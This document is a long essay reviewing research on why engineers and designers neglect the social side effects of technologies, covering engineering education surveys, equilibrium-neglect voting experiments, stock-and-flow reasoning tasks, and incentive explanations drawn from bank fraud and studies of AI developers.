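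Schiff, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development*, surveyed new students at Georgia Tech in 2017 and again in 2021. Of the 2,995 students invited, 845 answered the first survey and 124 answered both. On seven-point scales, personal social awareness and professional development hardly changed, but professional connectedness, roughly the wish to use one's profession to help others, fell from 5.65 to 5.43. The stable scores were already above 6, so they had little room to rise.

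Their interviews suggest that awareness and commitment can change independently. Of 19 students, 13 grew in social responsibility, mostly by becoming more aware of social problems, but students also tended to lose confidence that they could do anything about such problems at work. One complained of constantly having to "make business cases for ethics". Courses played a small part in these changes. Only 20% of the students surveyed encountered questions of social responsibility at least monthly in their major, compared with 68% through their own reading and viewing.

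A study at California State University may eventually show whether Cech's result holds for less privileged students. In *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, Wilson and Bowen (2025) plan to ask engineering students on five campuses Cech's questions every year from autumn 2025. About half the system's undergraduates receive federal grants for students with low incomes, whereas the average family income in Cech's sample was about $99,000. The paper has no results yet. The design has no comparison group from other subjects, so even a clear decline in concern would not show that engineering courses caused it.

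### Who leaves engineering

The profession could also become less concerned with society without anyone changing their mind, if the most socially motivated students switch to other subjects. Bielefeldt (2017), in *Disengaging or Disappearing?*, describes an interview study of 34 first-year students. Ten had chosen engineering largely to help disadvantaged people, and seven of them left it within three years, compared with four of the other 24.

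Bielefeldt then looked for the same pattern in surveys of four entering classes at one large public university:

| Entering class | Left engineering, high social responsibility | Left engineering, others |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 45% | 28% |
| 2012 | 44% | 34% |
| 2014 | 39% | 34% |
| 2015 | 23% | 28% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the difference for the 2011 class came close (p = 0.08). Bielefeldt had followed the later classes for less time, so more of those students may have left afterwards. The survey was also a crude measure of motivation. Some students whose interviews put them in the most socially motivated group had quite low survey scores.

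Even if we accept the 2011 figures, the effect on the profession is modest. Students with high scores made up 33 of the 122 who entered, or 27%, and about 18 of the 82 who remained after the departures, or 22%.

Students rarely left engineering only because it lacked social content. The interviewed students who switched also mentioned dull courses, a lack of choice, difficulty with core subjects and unsupportive teachers. But the lack of social content may have been the deciding factor for some of them. If so, engineering education would still be narrowing the profession's concern by driving out students who care about social effects.

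Students leaving engineering do not explain the decline Cech found, because the 2010 analysis compared first-year and later answers only for students who stayed. Studies of this kind do not measure the effect of departures, so they could understate how much concern narrows across the profession.

### Do students in other subjects change too?

Cech's theory needs a comparison with other fields, because a decline that happens to all students can't be attributed to engineering education. The comparative evidence is thin. Howland and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Alexander Astin, which found engineering graduates more pessimistic than others about their ability to change society, and work by Linda Sax and others from 2000, which found engineering students less committed to social action than their peers. These gaps could exist because of who chooses engineering.

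The Georgia Tech study comes closer to a fair test, because 41% of its 124 students were not engineering majors. Among students who arrived with the same overall score and had similar backgrounds, engineering majors finished about 0.19 points lower than other majors on the seven-point scale, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. This supports Cech's view that something about engineering matters.

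The study still has only one small sample, from a university where, as Schiff and colleagues say, even the non-engineers are exposed to engineering culture. Also, if engineers arrived less concerned than others, adjusting for their first survey scores, which contain some error, would remove only part of that gap, and the rest would look like an effect of their education. A larger study could follow students in engineering and other subjects, such as economics and biology, from their first week to their last, using the same questions.

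### From concern to foresight

Even if engineering education does reduce concern, this explains why engineers have neglected the side effects of interventions only if less concerned engineers foresee fewer side effects or give less weight to those they foresee. The surveys don't test either possibility, because they measure what students value and include no questions about how people would respond to a particular device.

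People who care more about social harms are not necessarily better at foreseeing them. A student who cares deeply about road deaths may never think of the extra trips that a safety device encourages, while a cynic who expects everyone to exploit any new rule may predict the response well. Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" even suggests that passionate concern for one good result can make people worse at noticing other results. Concern is more relevant to how much weight people give a harm they have already noticed, because they presumably do more about it if they care about the people it affects.

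Two surveys of working engineers come a little closer to measuring behaviour. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), Cech and Finelli asked 120 engineers to imagine a problem on a team designing a phone camera. In one version, a supervisor had falsified data about toxic materials, and in another, data about the camera's failure to recognise some skin tones. Engineers who remembered undergraduate training in public welfare were less likely to call the problem irrelevant to their work and less uncomfortable about reporting it. But the survey described the problem to them, so they didn't have to notice it themselves.

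*Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, by Goldenkoff and Cech, reports a larger survey of over 500 engineers, in which those with such training were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have acted on one. Noticing an issue is closer to foresight, although spotting an existing problem is easier than predicting a future one. The comparison also relies on memory, and people who care about ethics may be more likely both to remember a lecture on it and to describe an awkward incident at work as an ethical issue.

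Researchers could test this view directly by describing the same real intervention to first-year and final-year students in several subjects, asking them to predict how people responded, and scoring the predictions against what happened. If engineering education narrows foresight, final-year engineering students should do worse than first-year ones, or at least show less improvement than students in other subjects. Tests that compare reasoning across fields of study come closer to this than attitude surveys do.

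## The view that most people neglect how others will respond

Some economists think that people in general underestimate how much others will change their behaviour when a rule or a price changes, an error called equilibrium neglect. If they are right, engineering courses may not be to blame for engineers' poor foresight.

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by acting differently while everyone else carries on as before. A new policy or device can move people from one equilibrium to another, and according to this view, most people neglect that move.

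### A vote between two games

It is hard to prove that voters or designers make this mistake in real life, because people disagree about what a policy will do and about what they want from it. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2017), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, avoided the problem with a laboratory experiment in which one option was clearly better. They recruited 768 students from Berkeley and Brown, who played games in pairs for money. In each round, both players chose between two actions, which the researchers call cooperating and defecting (the students saw only the labels "1" and "2"). A player's points depended on both choices and on which game the pair was playing:

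| You | Other player | Prisoners' Dilemma | Harmony Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperates | 9 | 8 |
| Cooperate | Defects | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Defect | Defects | 5 | 1 |

In the Prisoners' Dilemma, a player earns more points by defecting, whatever the other player does (11 instead of 9 if the other cooperates, and 5 instead of 3 if the other defects). Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 5 points each, although they would have got 9 each by cooperating. The Harmony Game is the same game with a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. The tax lowers every payoff, but a player now earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does (8 instead of 7, or 2 instead of 1), so two self-interested players both cooperate and get 8 points each.

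The tax therefore gains each player 3 points, but only because behaviour changes. If both players kept defecting, each would lose 4 points, which is the direct effect. A player who then switches to cooperating gains 1 point, and gains another 6 when the other player also switches, for a total of −4 + 1 + 6 = 3. Someone who considers only the direct effect sees the tax as a loss of 4 points for each player.

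In the main version, students in groups of six played five rounds of the Prisoners' Dilemma, each round against a different group member. They then moved to new groups and voted on which game to play for the next five rounds. They could compare the two payoff tables side by side and take as long as they liked. After voting, but before hearing the result, they estimated how likely a random player in a similar experiment was to cooperate in each game. Accurate estimates earned extra money.

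The Prisoners' Dilemma won 53.6% of the vote, which was a mistake in practice as well as in theory. In groups where a computer picked the game, players cooperated 92% of the time in the Harmony Game and 16% of the time in the Prisoners' Dilemma. In the groups that voted, players averaged 7.74 points a round when playing the Harmony Game and 5.90 when playing the Prisoners' Dilemma.

The students' estimates help to explain the votes. On average they expected the tax to raise cooperation by 35 percentage points, less than half the real difference of 76. If the other player cooperates with probability *p* in the Prisoners' Dilemma and *q* in the Harmony Game, a student who picks the better action in each game can expect 5 + 6*p* points in the first and 2 + 6*q* in the second. So the Harmony Game is worth more only if *q* exceeds *p* by more than 0.5. The gap of 0.35 that students expected makes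 the tax seem to lower their score by 0.9 points a round, but with the real gap of 0.76 it raises their score by nearly 1.6.

"Neglect" is a slightly misleading word here, because even students who voted for the Prisoners' Dilemma expected cooperation to rise by about 20 points under the tax. They foresaw the direction of the response but badly underestimated its size, so a checklist that only reminded them that people respond to taxes might not have changed their votes.

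### Whether the beliefs caused the votes

Students who expected less change were more likely to vote for the Prisoners' Dilemma, but that doesn't prove their beliefs caused their votes. A student might dislike the tax, vote against it, and then report whatever belief makes the vote look sensible. So Dal Bó and colleagues ran another experiment with 192 students, in which they changed people's beliefs at random.

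The experimenters decided in advance that each student would defect in the Prisoners' Dilemma and cooperate in the Harmony Game. They also replaced the other player with a computer that cooperated about as often as certain groups in the earlier experiment had. Before voting, half the students saw real figures from groups that had cooperated 50% of the time in both games. The other half saw real figures from groups that had cooperated 17% of the time in the Prisoners' Dilemma and 83% in the Harmony Game. Of the students shown equal cooperation rates, 76% voted for the Prisoners' Dilemma, compared with 42% of those shown the large difference.

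Because students were randomly assigned the figures they saw, the information must have caused most or all of that 34-point gap. How strongly beliefs affect votes is less clear. The information raised the average expected difference in cooperation by only 16 points, from 20 to 36, so each extra point seems to have cut the vote for the worse game by about 2 points (34 ÷ 16). But the plausible range runs from 1.2 to 7, and simple comparisons between students give an estimate well under 1. People may not report their beliefs precisely.

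This experiment also rules out generosity towards the other player, because the other player was a computer. Students might instead have disliked the word "tax", or preferred the game they already knew. To check, the researchers had some students in the main experiment start with the Harmony Game and vote on moving to the Prisoners' Dilemma. Their instructions mentioned a subsidy but no tax. Half of them still voted for the Prisoners' Dilemma.

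This reversed version is closer to the usual complaint about technology. While both players still cooperate, the change gives each of them 1 extra point (9 instead of 8), so a designer who tested it on people with fixed habits would report a success. But players can now gain by defecting, and once both defect, each gets 5 points, 3 fewer than before the change. The behavioural response removes 4 points against a direct gain of 1, so the offset is 400%.

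Experience helped some students but not all. When students voted again before each of five rounds, support for the Prisoners' Dilemma fell from 51% to 28%. By the last vote, about three-quarters of the students still choosing it had already played the Harmony Game, and most of those had seen cooperation rise enough to make the Harmony Game the better choice. Designers often learn from users similarly, by releasing new versions. The main experiment is more like a first launch, when nobody has seen how people will behave.

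### Reforms for people who expect the worst

A reformer who faces this problem can try to correct people's beliefs or design a reform that appeals even to people who keep the wrong beliefs. *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) tested the second approach in a laboratory in Valencia. The experiments had 1,104 participants in total. In each of the three main versions, 120 people played the same Prisoners' Dilemma and then chose between keeping it and adopting one particular reform.

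One reform was the tax from the earlier experiment. Another kept the tax and added a rule called "priority", which made a player who defected against a cooperator pay that cooperator 5 points. The last reform dropped the tax and raised this payment to 8 points. The instructions never used words like "tax" or "punishment".

| You | Other player | No reform | Tax | Tax and priority | Priority only |
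|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperates | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Cooperate | Defects | 3 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Defect | Cooperates | 11 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Defect | Defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Support for reform | | | 27.5% | 41.7% | 70% |

A pessimist who plans to cooperate after the reform, but thinks the other player will keep defecting, expects 2 points under the tax. That is worse than the 5 points from mutual defection with no reform. With priority added, the pessimist expects 7 points, and with priority alone, 11. The forecast is still wrong, but it no longer leads to a vote against the reform. Nobody has to make the payment once both players cooperate.

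The rise from 27.5% to 41.7% is easier to interpret, because both of those reforms give players 8 points when they cooperate. The priority-only reform gives them 9, so some of its extra support may have come from people who noticed the higher payoff.

Most people still rejected the combination of tax and priority, partly because they were too optimistic about the game they had just played. In that version, even after five rounds of the Prisoners' Dilemma, they overestimated cooperation in it by 26 percentage points. On average, they expected 76.5% cooperation after the reform. Someone who expected this would still do better to reject the reform if they thought more than about 46% of players cooperated without it. A similar calculation for the priority-only reform gives a threshold of about 74%. So people can misjudge a change because they misjudge the present as well as the future.

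Some countries already give registered organ donors priority on the waiting list if they need an organ themselves. This makes registering attractive even to someone who doubts that many others will do it.

The economist Bnaya Dreyfuss (2026) applied a similar idea to congestion pricing, a charge for driving in busy areas. In *Equilibrium Neglect and Political Feasibility*, Dreyfuss surveyed people in six American metropolitan areas and found them too pessimistic about how much a charge would reduce traffic. Those who were more pessimistic opposed it more strongly. When the proposal included compensation that would be paid only if traffic stayed heavy, support rose significantly, especially among people who might receive it.

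Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues find in *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* that speeds inside the charging zone rose by about 10%. Roads across the metropolitan area also got faster, and the charge had little effect on visits to shops and restaurants. So anyone who expected New York's drivers to ignore the charge was wrong, but we can't tell from one city how much traffic would fall elsewhere.

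Dreyfuss also surveyed state legislators and civil servants, who are closer to being designers than voters are. Both groups recognised that the compensation would make the charge more popular, but civil servants still preferred more conventional tools. The civil servants seem to have foreseen a public reaction and given it less weight than something else, which equilibrium neglect doesn't explain.

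In these results, people who underestimated the response to a tax or a road charge overlooked a helpful response, and so opposed something that would have worked. Critics of engineers usually have in mind a designer who overlooks a harmful one. If designers also tend to underestimate responses, they will abandon some good ideas because they can't imagine people adapting to them, and nobody writes case studies about those ideas.

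The public does sometimes notice a response. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that voters may put too much faith in new roads because they forget that better roads attract more drivers, but a survey covered in Streetsblog's *Study Two Thirds of Americans Know Highway Expansions Don't Cure Traffic* (2023) suggests that most Americans have noticed this. The advocacy group Smart Growth America co-commissioned the survey, so its wording may have favoured that answer. Still, people have watched widened roads fill up again for decades, so they could have learned about this response from experience.

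According to Streetsblog, American transport officials spent more than a third of their capital budgets on expanding the road network in 2019. They presumably knew at least as much about induced traffic as the average driver, and they may have wanted the extra trips or faced political pressure to build. The spending by itself is therefore poor evidence that they forgot how drivers would respond.

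### Does training make a difference?

The voting experiments contain some evidence about education, though none about engineers specifically. Dal Bó and colleagues recorded whether students were majoring in economics, a field where equilibrium is a basic idea. Economics majors were 3 percentage points more likely than other students with similar beliefs to vote for the worse game, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. Majors might also differ in their beliefs, but when the researchers left beliefs out of the analysis, they again found no reliable link between personal characteristics and votes. Students' answers in a guessing game that economists use to measure strategic reasoning didn't predict their votes either.

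General ability may matter more. Ghidoni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nunnari and others in which people with higher cognitive ability gave more support to efficient reforms. They also note that 53% of the American students in the matching version of the original experiment voted against the tax, compared with 72.5% in Valencia. They say one plausible reason is that the American students attended Berkeley and Brown, which are much more selective than a large public university.

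This might give engineers a small advantage, since engineering degrees select people who are good at mathematics. But Nunnari's study also found more support for reform among people who believed that *other citizens* could understand it and adjust. An engineer who is very good at mathematics but thinks of users as careless or stupid could still underestimate how cleverly they will respond.

Experts do disagree with the public on subjects they have studied. *Understanding Support for Cost-Ineffective Environmental Policy Instruments* compares a sample of the public with environmental economists. Members of the public thought that market-based policies would raise consumers' energy bills more than standards would, and the economists disagreed. Educational videos about how costs reach consumers moved the public's beliefs closer to the economists'. This suggests that people can learn how others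 respond in a particular market, but the survey measures agreement with experts, not accuracy in predicting outcomes. It also gives little evidence on whether an engineer would predict how people will use a new app better or worse than a teacher would.

### Filling a bathtub

Psychologists and management researchers have tested technically trained people more directly on a simpler skill, working out how a quantity builds up over time. They call the quantity a "stock" and the rate at which it rises or falls a "flow". In a bathtub, the water is a stock and the stream from the tap is a flow. Many social effects, such as traffic on a road or a backlog of complaints, build up in the same way.

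For *Bathtub Dynamics* (2000), Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave tasks of this kind to students at the MIT Sloan School of Management. In the easiest one, a bathtub starts with 100 litres and drains at a constant 50 litres per second. The tap runs at 75 litres per second for four seconds, then at 25 for four seconds, and the pattern repeats. Students have to draw a graph of the amount of water over time. The tub gains 25 litres per second for the first four seconds, reaching 200 litres, then loses 25 litres per second over the next four, returning to 100.

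In a slightly harder version, the inflow changes steadily. The net flow (inflow minus outflow) starts at +50 litres per second, falls in a straight line to −50 after four seconds, and climbs back to +50 after eight. The water gained in the first two seconds is the area of a triangle, ½ × 2 × 50 = 50 litres. Each later two-second stretch adds or removes the same amount:

| Time (seconds) | Net flow (litres per second) | Water in the tub (litres) |
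|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 150 |
| 4 | −50 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | +50 | 100 |

The water level is lowest at six seconds, when the inflow has already been rising for two seconds, because the level keeps falling as long as more water leaves than enters. It is easy to draw the level with the same shape as the inflow by mistake, which puts its lowest point at four seconds.

The same mistake can mislead a designer after a launch. Suppose a new ordering system prompts 100 complaints a week, and staff can resolve 60. An update then cuts new complaints to 80 a week. A chart of complaints received shows a 20% improvement, but the backlog is still growing by 20 a week, so customers wait longer and longer.

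Another of Booth Sweeney and Sterman's tasks adds a delay. A factory aims to keep a fixed stock of finished goods. Weekly orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000, but the factory needs four weeks to change its production, and during those weeks it ships 4,000 more items than it makes. If production then rises to 11,000 and stays there, the stock stops shrinking but never recovers. To refill it in another four weeks, the factory would have to make 12,000 a week. So production has to overshoot demand, and an observer who doesn't expect this could easily mistake it for bad management.

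The MIT students had unusually strong backgrounds in mathematics and science, and none of the tasks required more than school mathematics. But Booth Sweeney and Sterman describe the results as "quite poor", with persistent and systematic errors. Performance did not vary systematically with what the students had studied before, so a technical education gave them no clear advantage or disadvantage. This is probably the most relevant result for comparing engineers with others. However, everyone in the sample had chosen, and got into, the same business school, and engineers who go on to study management may not be typical engineers.

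Researchers usually blame poor performance in complex systems on their complexity, which overwhelms people who would understand each part separately. Booth Sweeney and Sterman doubt this, because their students struggled with the parts. If they are right, giving designers a larger diagram of the social system may achieve little when they misread how a single quantity in it will change. (In 2000 they also found little evidence on whether courses in systems thinking improve matters.)

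Florian Kapmeier later gave bathtub tasks to management students in Stuttgart over four years, and they too did poorly. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) showed people a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Nearly everyone could find the minute when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest. Cronin and colleagues tested whether confusion about the graph, an unfamiliar setting or lack of effort explained the errors, and concluded that none of them did. Many people seemed to assume that a stock should follow the same pattern as its inflow.

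### Dörner's town and region

In *The Logic of Failure* (1996), the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes his studies of people in much more complicated situations. In one computer simulation, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen, with almost unlimited power. In another, a dozen people managed Tanaland, an imaginary region in East Africa, and tried to improve its inhabitants' lives.

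Most participants in Tanaland did well at first. They improved farming and medical care, so the population grew, but they didn't prepare for it to outgrow the food supply, and a famine followed. Killing rats and monkeys protected the crops for a while, but the insects these animals ate then multiplied, and leopards that had hunted the animals began to attack cattle.

Dörner found that people tended to deal with whichever problem was most visible and paid too little attention to side effects and slow trends. The better mayors of Lohhausen asked more often why things happened and tested their guesses. Scores on intelligence tests did not predict success. These habits have little to do with engineering in particular. But the simulated inhabitants behaved only as the programmers had specified, so the experiments measured how well people coped with a model of a society, which may differ from a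 real one.

### An experiment to compare professions

None of these studies compares how well different professions foresee the social effects of a technology. The bathtub tasks come closest to comparing people by training, but they involve no one who reacts strategically. The voting experiments do involve people who react to incentives, but they include no technology and hardly any information about profession. Engineers could be average at both tasks and still be worse than nurses at predicting what a nurse will do with an alarm that goes off too often.

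Even if engineers are no worse than average at predicting others' responses, their mistakes can do more damage. A driver who misjudges how others will respond to a new road may waste an hour, while a designer who makes the same mistake in a navigation app can waste an hour for everyone who uses it. Engineers would therefore still need to check their predictions, but replacing them with people from other professions would be unlikely to help much.

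A proper comparison would recruit, say, software engineers, civil engineers, economists, nurses and teachers with similar experience and scores on a numeracy test. Each person would read the plans for several real interventions whose results researchers have measured but few people know. Kentucky's bail reform would be a good example, because judges often departed from its recommendation.

The order of the questions would matter, because each failure needs a different test:

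1. Participants first write down everything they would want to know before predicting the result, with no hint that judges matter. This shows who leaves the response out.
2. They then learn that judges can override the recommendation, and forecast the release rate. This shows who forecasts the response wrongly.
3. Finally they see the true figure and decide whether to launch the reform, change it or drop it. This shows how much weight they give to a response they know about.

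Participants should also make some predictions that don't depend on people, such as how long a battery will last. Otherwise, a profession that is bad at forecasting in general might seem especially bad at predicting people. The sample would also need to be fairly large. If 50% of one profession and 40% of another mention the judges, a study with one case per person needs about 390 people from each profession to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

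If engineers mention the judges less often than others do but forecast just as well once somebody has pointed them out, the problem is probably their training or their models. If every profession mentions the judges but expects them to comply far more than they did, engineers share a general limit in predicting how people respond. If engineers forecast as well as anyone but are more willing to launch the reform unchanged, better forecasts won't help, and researchers should look at what engineers value and what their employers reward.

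## The view that designers lack reasons to look

A designer may be able to work out how people will respond to a device but never do it because nobody pays for the work, asks for it or allows time for it. People who hold this view care less about what designers know than about who suffers when they get it wrong, since a designer loses nothing by ignoring effects that fall on others.

The best-known version of the argument comes from computer security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses. He expected trouble wherever the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails.

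### Who paid for phantom withdrawals

When a bank customer denies making a cash machine withdrawal, either the bank or the customer has to take the loss. In the United States, after a court believed a customer over the bank's experts, the Federal Reserve made banks refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. As Anderson describes in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

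In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in these countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. Some American customers lied to get refunds, but this cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

The American banks spent less even though they had more to lose. In a later memoir, *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls being puzzled by this until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the risk. The law shielded British banks, so they got "lazy and careless". Moral hazard explains the fraud better than the spending. Part of the answer may be that American banks, which had to pay for each disputed withdrawal, learned which frauds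 were happening and spent their money on those.

British banks had much less chance to learn. They turned complaints away and kept no central record of them, so they couldn't see patterns of fraud. They also misread the evidence they had. They reasoned that a computer fault would cause disputed withdrawals all over the country. Most of the disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks concluded that careless customers were to blame. But bank staff who stole cards and PINs also tended to use them near the victim's home, so their thefts made the banks more confident in their systems.

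In June 1992 the responsible British minister put errors at no more than two in three million transactions. Under pressure from a lawsuit, the official figure then rose in stages to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as many. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000, which would give about a quarter of weekly users a problem at some point in 50 years. (Anderson was working as an expert for the customers in that lawsuit.)

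The comparison covers only a few countries, and their banks probably differed in other ways. But it is still useful evidence, because the banks all ran similar machines and employed similar engineers.

### When it doesn't pay to find out

A firm that ignores other people's losses can end up knowing nothing about them. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 20% chance that its cash machines have a flaw that will lead to £5 million of fraud. An investigation costs £200,000 and will certainly find the flaw if it exists. The bank can then spend £2 million on a repair that prevents the fraud.

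If the bank bears all the losses, repairing the flaw saves it £3 million. With a 20% chance that the flaw exists, the investigation is worth £600,000 on average, three times what it costs. The result changes if customers bear some of the losses:

| Bank's share of losses | Bank's saving from repairing a known flaw | Average value of investigating | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £3 million | £600,000 | Investigates, and repairs any flaw |
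| 50% | £0.5 million | £100,000 | Doesn't investigate, but would repair a known flaw |
| 10% | None | None | Doesn't investigate, and wouldn't repair a known flaw |

At a 10% share, the flaw costs the bank only £500,000, so it won't pay £2 million for the repair. An investigation is therefore worth nothing to the bank, because it wouldn't act on the result. For the bank and its customers together, though, investigating is worth £400,000 more than it costs.

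More generally, if *s* is the bank's share, the bank repairs a known flaw when 5*s* > 2, which means a share above 40%. It investigates only when 0.2 × (5*s* − 2) > 0.2, which requires a share above 60%. A bank with a share between 40% and 60% doesn't investigate, but it can truthfully say that it would have fixed the problem if it had known.

Weak incentives make the causes of neglect harder to tell apart. A designer who leaves out a social response looks ignorant, but that ignorance may result from weak incentives. Under Learned Hand's rule, the bank should count everyone's losses, but it counts only its own share.

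That share can be very small. Anderson borrows an example from Varian in which criminals take over many people's computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. A computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but probably wouldn't pay even $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon.

Competition adds to the problem because users and developers in software markets tend to gather around the leading product, so a firm that launches late may never catch up. Anderson therefore considers it rational for firms to ship early and fix the security later. Requiring an independent check does not always help. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying security products, the vendor pays the evaluator, so vendors have a reason to shop around for the evaluator who asks the fewest questions.

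### Researchers who called it important

Anderson's argument is mostly about firms, and individual designers face different rewards. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers from ten North American universities whose applied research had led, or could lead, to systems for the public.

All 20 said that it was important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it and four said they spent none. Eighteen had already seen their own work have unintended consequences, and several of those had dropped a project or changed direction as a result, so lack of experience does not explain this.

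One reason the researchers gave was that universities reward publications, and stopping to think about side effects delays the next paper. Many also said they had no method for considering them, although none had tried the card decks and other tools that already exist. Some relied on their university's ethics board to catch problems, but in the United States these boards protect study participants, and federal rules bar them from reviewing the effects of research on society.

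Others trusted their good intentions. One professor, whose research tries to reduce an existing problem, said "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". This reasoning is mistaken. A good aim is some evidence that the direct effect will be good, but the behavioural response depends on other people's aims. If designers reason this way, those with the best motives may check the least for side effects.

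Of these reasons, only the pressure to publish is clearly an incentive. Researchers who have no method lack a skill, and those who rely on ethics boards misunderstand what the boards do. Stronger incentives might still help with both problems, because a researcher with something to lose would probably soon find out what the board had checked.

### Makers of security software

Companies should have more reason to look for side effects than universities do, because they can lose customers. For *Security and Privacy Software Creators' Perspectives on Unintended Consequences*, Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 people who make products such as password managers, secure messengers and VPNs (which hide a user's internet traffic). The interviewees cared a great deal about protecting users, and most worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people.

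They still had no systematic way to anticipate side effects, and mostly waited for users to complain. Many said nobody on their team was responsible for anticipating side effects. A privacy engineer at a browser company said ethical risks were usually left to the privacy staff, who had no mandate to stop a feature because of them.

Good intentions were also a reason not to look for harm in this case. One VPN developer could not think of any way that downloading the product might harm someone, because it was meant to protect people's phones. Other participants knew that just having such software can be incriminating in some countries. The developer of a secure messenger mentioned people in Istanbul and Ankara who had gone to prison temporarily for installing one.

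A developer who waits for complaints loses little, but users have to suffer the harm before anyone learns about it. Ramulu and colleagues describe this as another case of moral hazard. Waiting is also unreliable, because some users will delete the product without explaining why. Makers of privacy software also avoid collecting the data that might show them who is having trouble.

The interviewers then went through a list of possible harms drawn from nine published toolkits, and participants began to discuss consequences that many of them had never considered. This fits the view that designers can foresee side effects but nobody asks them to, and it fits the abstraction explanation equally well.

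### Developers of AI products

Recent studies of AI developers give a more detailed picture of what competes with this work. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software with limited supervision. The developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product, such as poor performance, lost users or breaches of regulations. They also described what made it hard to reduce risks:

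| Obstacle | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Extra engineering work | 22 |
| Risk lay outside their own responsibility | 15 |
| Worse performance by the agent | 12 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 |
| Lack of time | 9 |

One developer considered regulation someone else's concern, saying, "I'm the tech guy." Job losses, among the public's main worries about AI, were not a central concern for these developers, but 14 of them worried about leaks of confidential or personal data. One gave such leaks priority because clients always ask about them, which suggests that developers look at a social harm when a customer cares about it.

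Practitioners elsewhere describe similar pressures. One participant in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) said that "we still need to drive revenue first". Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described workplaces that reward speed, scale and measurable performance.

The largest review of this research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 studies. More than 120 of them mention that companies give work on the social risks of AI lower priority than other AI development. Attention also seems to follow the law. Privacy, where regulation has been strongest, ranked first in each of four surveys that asked practitioners to compare concerns.

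However, more than 120 studies also found that practitioners lacked expertise or training. The review can't show which problem matters more, and each may cause the other. A company that doesn't value the work won't train people to do it, and untrained staff will struggle to show that it is worth paying for.

Conditions have improved somewhat. Studies since 2023 describe more specialised jobs and more formal procedures, and some companies now count documentation of a model's problems towards staff performance targets.

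### Is "no time" an excuse?

Most of this evidence is what people told interviewers. Deng and colleagues counted 106 interview studies, with an average of 27 participants each, but only two controlled experiments. Do and colleagues found that none of their 20 researchers considered consequences proactively, but with so small a sample, that result would be compatible with up to about 14% of all researchers doing so, even if the sample had been random.

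Hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that harm to society is unimportant, so interviewees' statements that they care about it should be treated with caution, as Do and colleagues themselves advise. Admitting to doing nothing about it is more embarrassing, so interviewees who say this are probably telling the truth. Their explanations are harder to judge, because people who blame deadlines or the publication system don't have to blame themselves.

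For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours watching meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce "responsible AI" (RAI) procedures. In the project meetings, RAI came up only once, in passing, and staff treated it as minor compared with client deadlines. One team filled in the risk assessment forms afterwards, purely to show clients that it had complied.

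So far this supports the incentives view, but many of the data scientists also thought the subject had nothing to do with their work. Nahar and colleagues then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners. Some read plain stories about harm from AI systems, while others read vivid and surprising ones. In one vivid story, maintenance software neglects a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it. People who read the vivid stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms and named five times as many new categories of harm.

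Nobody had changed the participants' pay or deadlines, so a lack of time can't be the only reason designers don't look. They may also assume there is nothing to find. But the participants had already set aside time for the study, and the same story might have much less effect the day before a launch.

Developers' own lists of risks are another source that doesn't depend on interviews. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares them with harms recorded in the news. Bias and limits in what AI systems can do account for more than 80% of the risks that developers list but only 51% of the recorded harms, so other kinds of harm make up a much smaller share of developers' lists than of the news record. Developers may not think of those other harms, or they may have no reason to list them. News reports are also a selective record.

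### Harms that cost designers their own users

Designers often miss side effects that hurt their own products, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. One company in the study by Ramulu and colleagues makes software that detects stalkerware, which abusers install on victims' phones to spy on them. The company added a warning feature that, in some cases, may have alerted the abuser. Complaints rose and users deleted the software. The company had an interest in foreseeing this, and its product was meant to protect the victims.

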